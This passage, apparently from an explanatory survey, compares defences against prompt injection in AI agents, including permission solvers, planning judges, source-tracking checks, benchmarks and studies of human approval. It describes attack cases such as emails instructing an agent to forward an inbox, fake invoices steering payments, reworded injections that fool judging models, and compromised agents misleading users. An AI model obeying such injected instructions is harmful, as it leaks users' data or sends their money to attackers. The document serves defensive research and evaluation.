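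A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each new set of rules with the old one. If the new rules only remove permissions, they take effect automatically, but if they add any, someone has to approve them. Suppose one of the recent emails contains a command to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model that writes the rules responds by proposing to allow forwarding. That proposal adds a permission, so it can't take effect until someone approves it.

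In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. However, the guarantee depends on the approver's judgment, because the solver can detect that permissions have grown but not whether the user would want them to. For example, Alice's request for a summary and the attacker's request to forward the inbox both arrive in emails, and both lead to a request for more permissions.

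*DRIFT* (2025) describes a system that uses additional language models to handle the same problem. One reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls and the values they should contain. A second judges whether any departure from that plan is acceptable. A third component deletes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the request. The system is more flexible than CaMeL, but an attacker may be able to word an injection so that the judging model accepts it.

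All these systems have to compare what the agent is about to do with some statement of what it should do. If the user says "pay £40 to this account", the software can check the payment exactly. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", it can check that the agent makes one payment, but the amount and account come from a file that an attacker may have edited. If the user says "do whatever the file says", the request gives the software nothing to check against. A guarantee can be no more precise than the user's request, unless the missing details come from a trusted source.

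### ROPE: trusting a named source

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to supply those details from trusted places. Many of an agent's sources already have reliable labels. A mail service can verify which address a message came from, and a bank keeps its own record of past payments. An attacker who writes "this is Alice" in an email still can't send it from Alice's verified address.

Before the agent starts work, a language model reads only the user's request and decides where each sensitive value may come from. Sensitive values are those an attacker could use to do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. The permitted sources are the request, people the user has named, and protected records of the user's actions. As the agent works, ordinary software labels everything the agent reads by origin. When the agent tries to send or change something, a fixed check tests whether each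 sensitive value appears, character for character, in one of its permitted sources. The check doesn't use a language model, so rewording an injection can't change the result for a given value.

This lets the agent complete some requests that a fixed plan can't handle. In one test, a user said that John had emailed about updating a code repository and asked the agent to follow John's instructions. DRIFT blocked the first step because it wasn't in the plan made from the request, while ROPE let the agent finish the job. In another test, the user asked the agent to send a summary "back to her", meaning a colleague called Lily. DRIFT's plan contained a guessed address for Lily. When the agent found her real address, DRIFT rejected it and let the summary go to the guessed one. ROPE accepted the real address because it came from an email Lily had sent.

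Ma and colleagues prove that no value found only in text an attacker could have written will reach a guarded part of a tool call. The proof assumes that the platform's labels are accurate and that the list of sensitive values is complete. The guarantee doesn't cover values the rules don't restrict, such as the wording of an email. An injection can also still persuade the agent to misuse an accepted value, for instance by sending Lily a file that the user never meant to share.

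ROPE treats the contents of an unsigned file as untrusted, even if the user names that file in the request. It would therefore block payment of the fake invoice that got past a filter in AutoDojo, because the attacker's account number appears only in the invoice. But it would also block payment of a genuine first invoice from a new supplier, for the same reason. The agent could still pay a supplier the user has paid before, since the bank's records contain the account number.

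### Sixty open-ended tasks

Most tests of these defences used AgentDojo, a benchmark that suits them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. A defence that makes an agent stick to its first plan can therefore look secure on AgentDojo while the agent still completes almost as many tasks.

AgentDyn combines 60 tasks in shopping, code repositories and daily life with attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Li and colleagues designed every task to require replanning and to include at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first. An agent that ignores all instructions in outside content can't get past that page.

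The table shows the results for agents running GPT-4o, except in the last row, where the defence is a separate model.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Marking off untrusted text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
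| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter (chooses tools at the start) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign (trained to resist) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL scored zero on both measures with all four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which can't include steps the agent discovers later. CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because an agent that took no actions would get the same score.

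The other defences failed in different ways. The two strictest filters removed helpful instructions along with hostile ones. Tool Filter removed tools at the start that the agent later needed. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions among 30 or more tools, and its mistakes built up until it blocked nearly every useful tool late in the task. PromptGuard2 discards a whole tool result when it detects an attack, and GPT-4o completed only 20.8% of user tasks with it in the attack cases, although it looks harmless in the table.

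Meta SecAlign had the best balance, and it restricts neither the agent's plan nor its tools. But it offers no guarantee, and the test used a well-known static attack that developers may have trained against. The same model was much easier to mislead in the experiments on commands close to the user's task.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. Their main comparison also uses older models, and they told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. Without that instruction, the agents kept stopping to ask, which lowered their scores. Stopping to ask might have been right in real use, so the benchmark is a harsh test of any design that relies on a person's approval.

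### What each defence costs

Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo's adaptive attacks against most of the same defences, on both sets of tasks. The table gives their results for agents running GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows the more successful of the static and adaptive attacks.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: static attack | AgentDojo: adaptive attack | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: stronger attack |
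|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 41.7% | 36.6% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 19.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

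The filters did badly once the attacker adapted. PIGuard stopped every static attack on AgentDojo, but 28.0% of adaptive ones succeeded, and the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. The systems that restrict actions did much better, because rewording a message doesn't change which account the attacker wants the agent to pay. But adapting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT, the only one of these systems that has a language model judge the agent's actions as it works.

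These results are evidence against a strict trade-off in which every gain in security brings an equal loss of usefulness. On AgentDojo, Progent beat PIGuard at both completing tasks and resisting adaptive attacks. Progent and ROPE each reduced utility by at most seven percentage points on each of the three models in the main comparison, whereas DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The losses were somewhat larger on two further models, at 10.6 points for Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 10.5 for ROPE on GPT-5.4-mini. With only 57 user tasks, seven points is four tasks, so small differences between defences are weak evidence that one is better than another.

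But AgentDojo contains few open-ended requests, and on those, Progent and DRIFT often limited the agent to reading. That stops the attacker from changing anything, but it also stops the agent from carrying out the tasks on the user's to-do list. On AgentDyn, the agent completed four of the 60 tasks with Progent, compared with 28 without a defence. Progent's small effect on task completion in AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of its effect on open-ended work.

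ROPE is the main evidence that an agent can do open-ended work and still have strong security. In the AutoDojo tests, the agent completed only two fewer of the 28 AgentDyn tasks with ROPE than without it. ROPE's own paper reports six fewer on the same model and benchmark, with an attack success rate of 0.3%. Across the four models in that paper, agents with ROPE completed 44.2% of the requests that left only a detail open, compared with 24.2% for DRIFT. Requests that left the action itself open were difficult for every defence, and no model completed three of the eight.

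Overlapping groups of researchers developed DRIFT, ROPE, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be valuable. ROPE did worse in AgentDojo's Slack setting, where the static attack succeeded 15.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how often an agent meets an attack. Suppose a completed task is worth $5 to the user and a successful attack costs $500. On AgentDojo, ROPE lowers the completion rate by 7.1 points, which costs about 36 cents a task. In each task where the agent meets the static attack, it saves

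$500 × (58.6% − 6.4%) = $261

so it pays for itself if more than about one task in 735 contains an attack. Replacing ROPE with CaMeL would cost another $1.67 a task and save a further $32 per attack, which is worthwhile only if attacks turn up in more than about 5% of tasks. A bank might still choose CaMeL to avoid a single ruinous loss.

### How well people review requests

When the software can't determine what the user wants, it can prompt the user to clarify. Progent does this when permissions grow, and Meta's Rule of Two also uses human approval as a fallback. This would let an agent stay broad, provided that people notice dangerous requests.

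People mostly don't reject dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

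This is a company's study of its own product, and it helped to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But the result fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

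Asking for permission less often would help only a little, since about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The content of the permission prompt seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report" and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

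They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

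More information clearly helped, but the study was too small to establish that the summary helped more than the log. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas attacks are rare in real use, so reviewers there would probably be less alert.

People are even worse at noticing when the agent itself is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work on tasks such as choosing a job candidate with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% of participants noticed. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the work and were easy to check. An approval screen should therefore take its facts from the software that carries out the actions, as in Hossain and colleagues' design, and not from the agent's account.

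Developers can combine these methods, but few have. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found a shortage of systems that require little effort from the user, state their rules formally and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement.

### The overnight mail again

A user who asks an agent to deal with whatever came in overnight hasn't specified any actions or said whom to trust. CaMeL has too little information to write a useful program, and DRIFT would probably reject most of the actions the emails call for. ROPE could let the agent pay a supplier the user has paid before, but it has no basis for trusting instructions from any particular sender. Progent would request more permissions each time an email called for a new kind of action.

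For requests like this, nobody has yet shown how to guarantee security without leaving much of the work undone, so the people who think breadth makes agents vulnerable are right about guarantees. Their argument is weaker for an agent that does many kinds of job but gets a clear request for each, because it can have narrow permissions during every task and still do a broad range of work over a week.

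The agent could also handle the overnight mail in stages. It could first read everything with no power to act, then give the user one list of proposed actions, showing who asked for each and what it would do. Ordinary software could then limit the agent to the actions the user approved. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take single actions, which suggests that people read plans more carefully, although some of those rejections were surely about the plan's quality and not its safety. A well-made fake invoice would also look much like a real one on the list, so the user would still have to recognise the account number.
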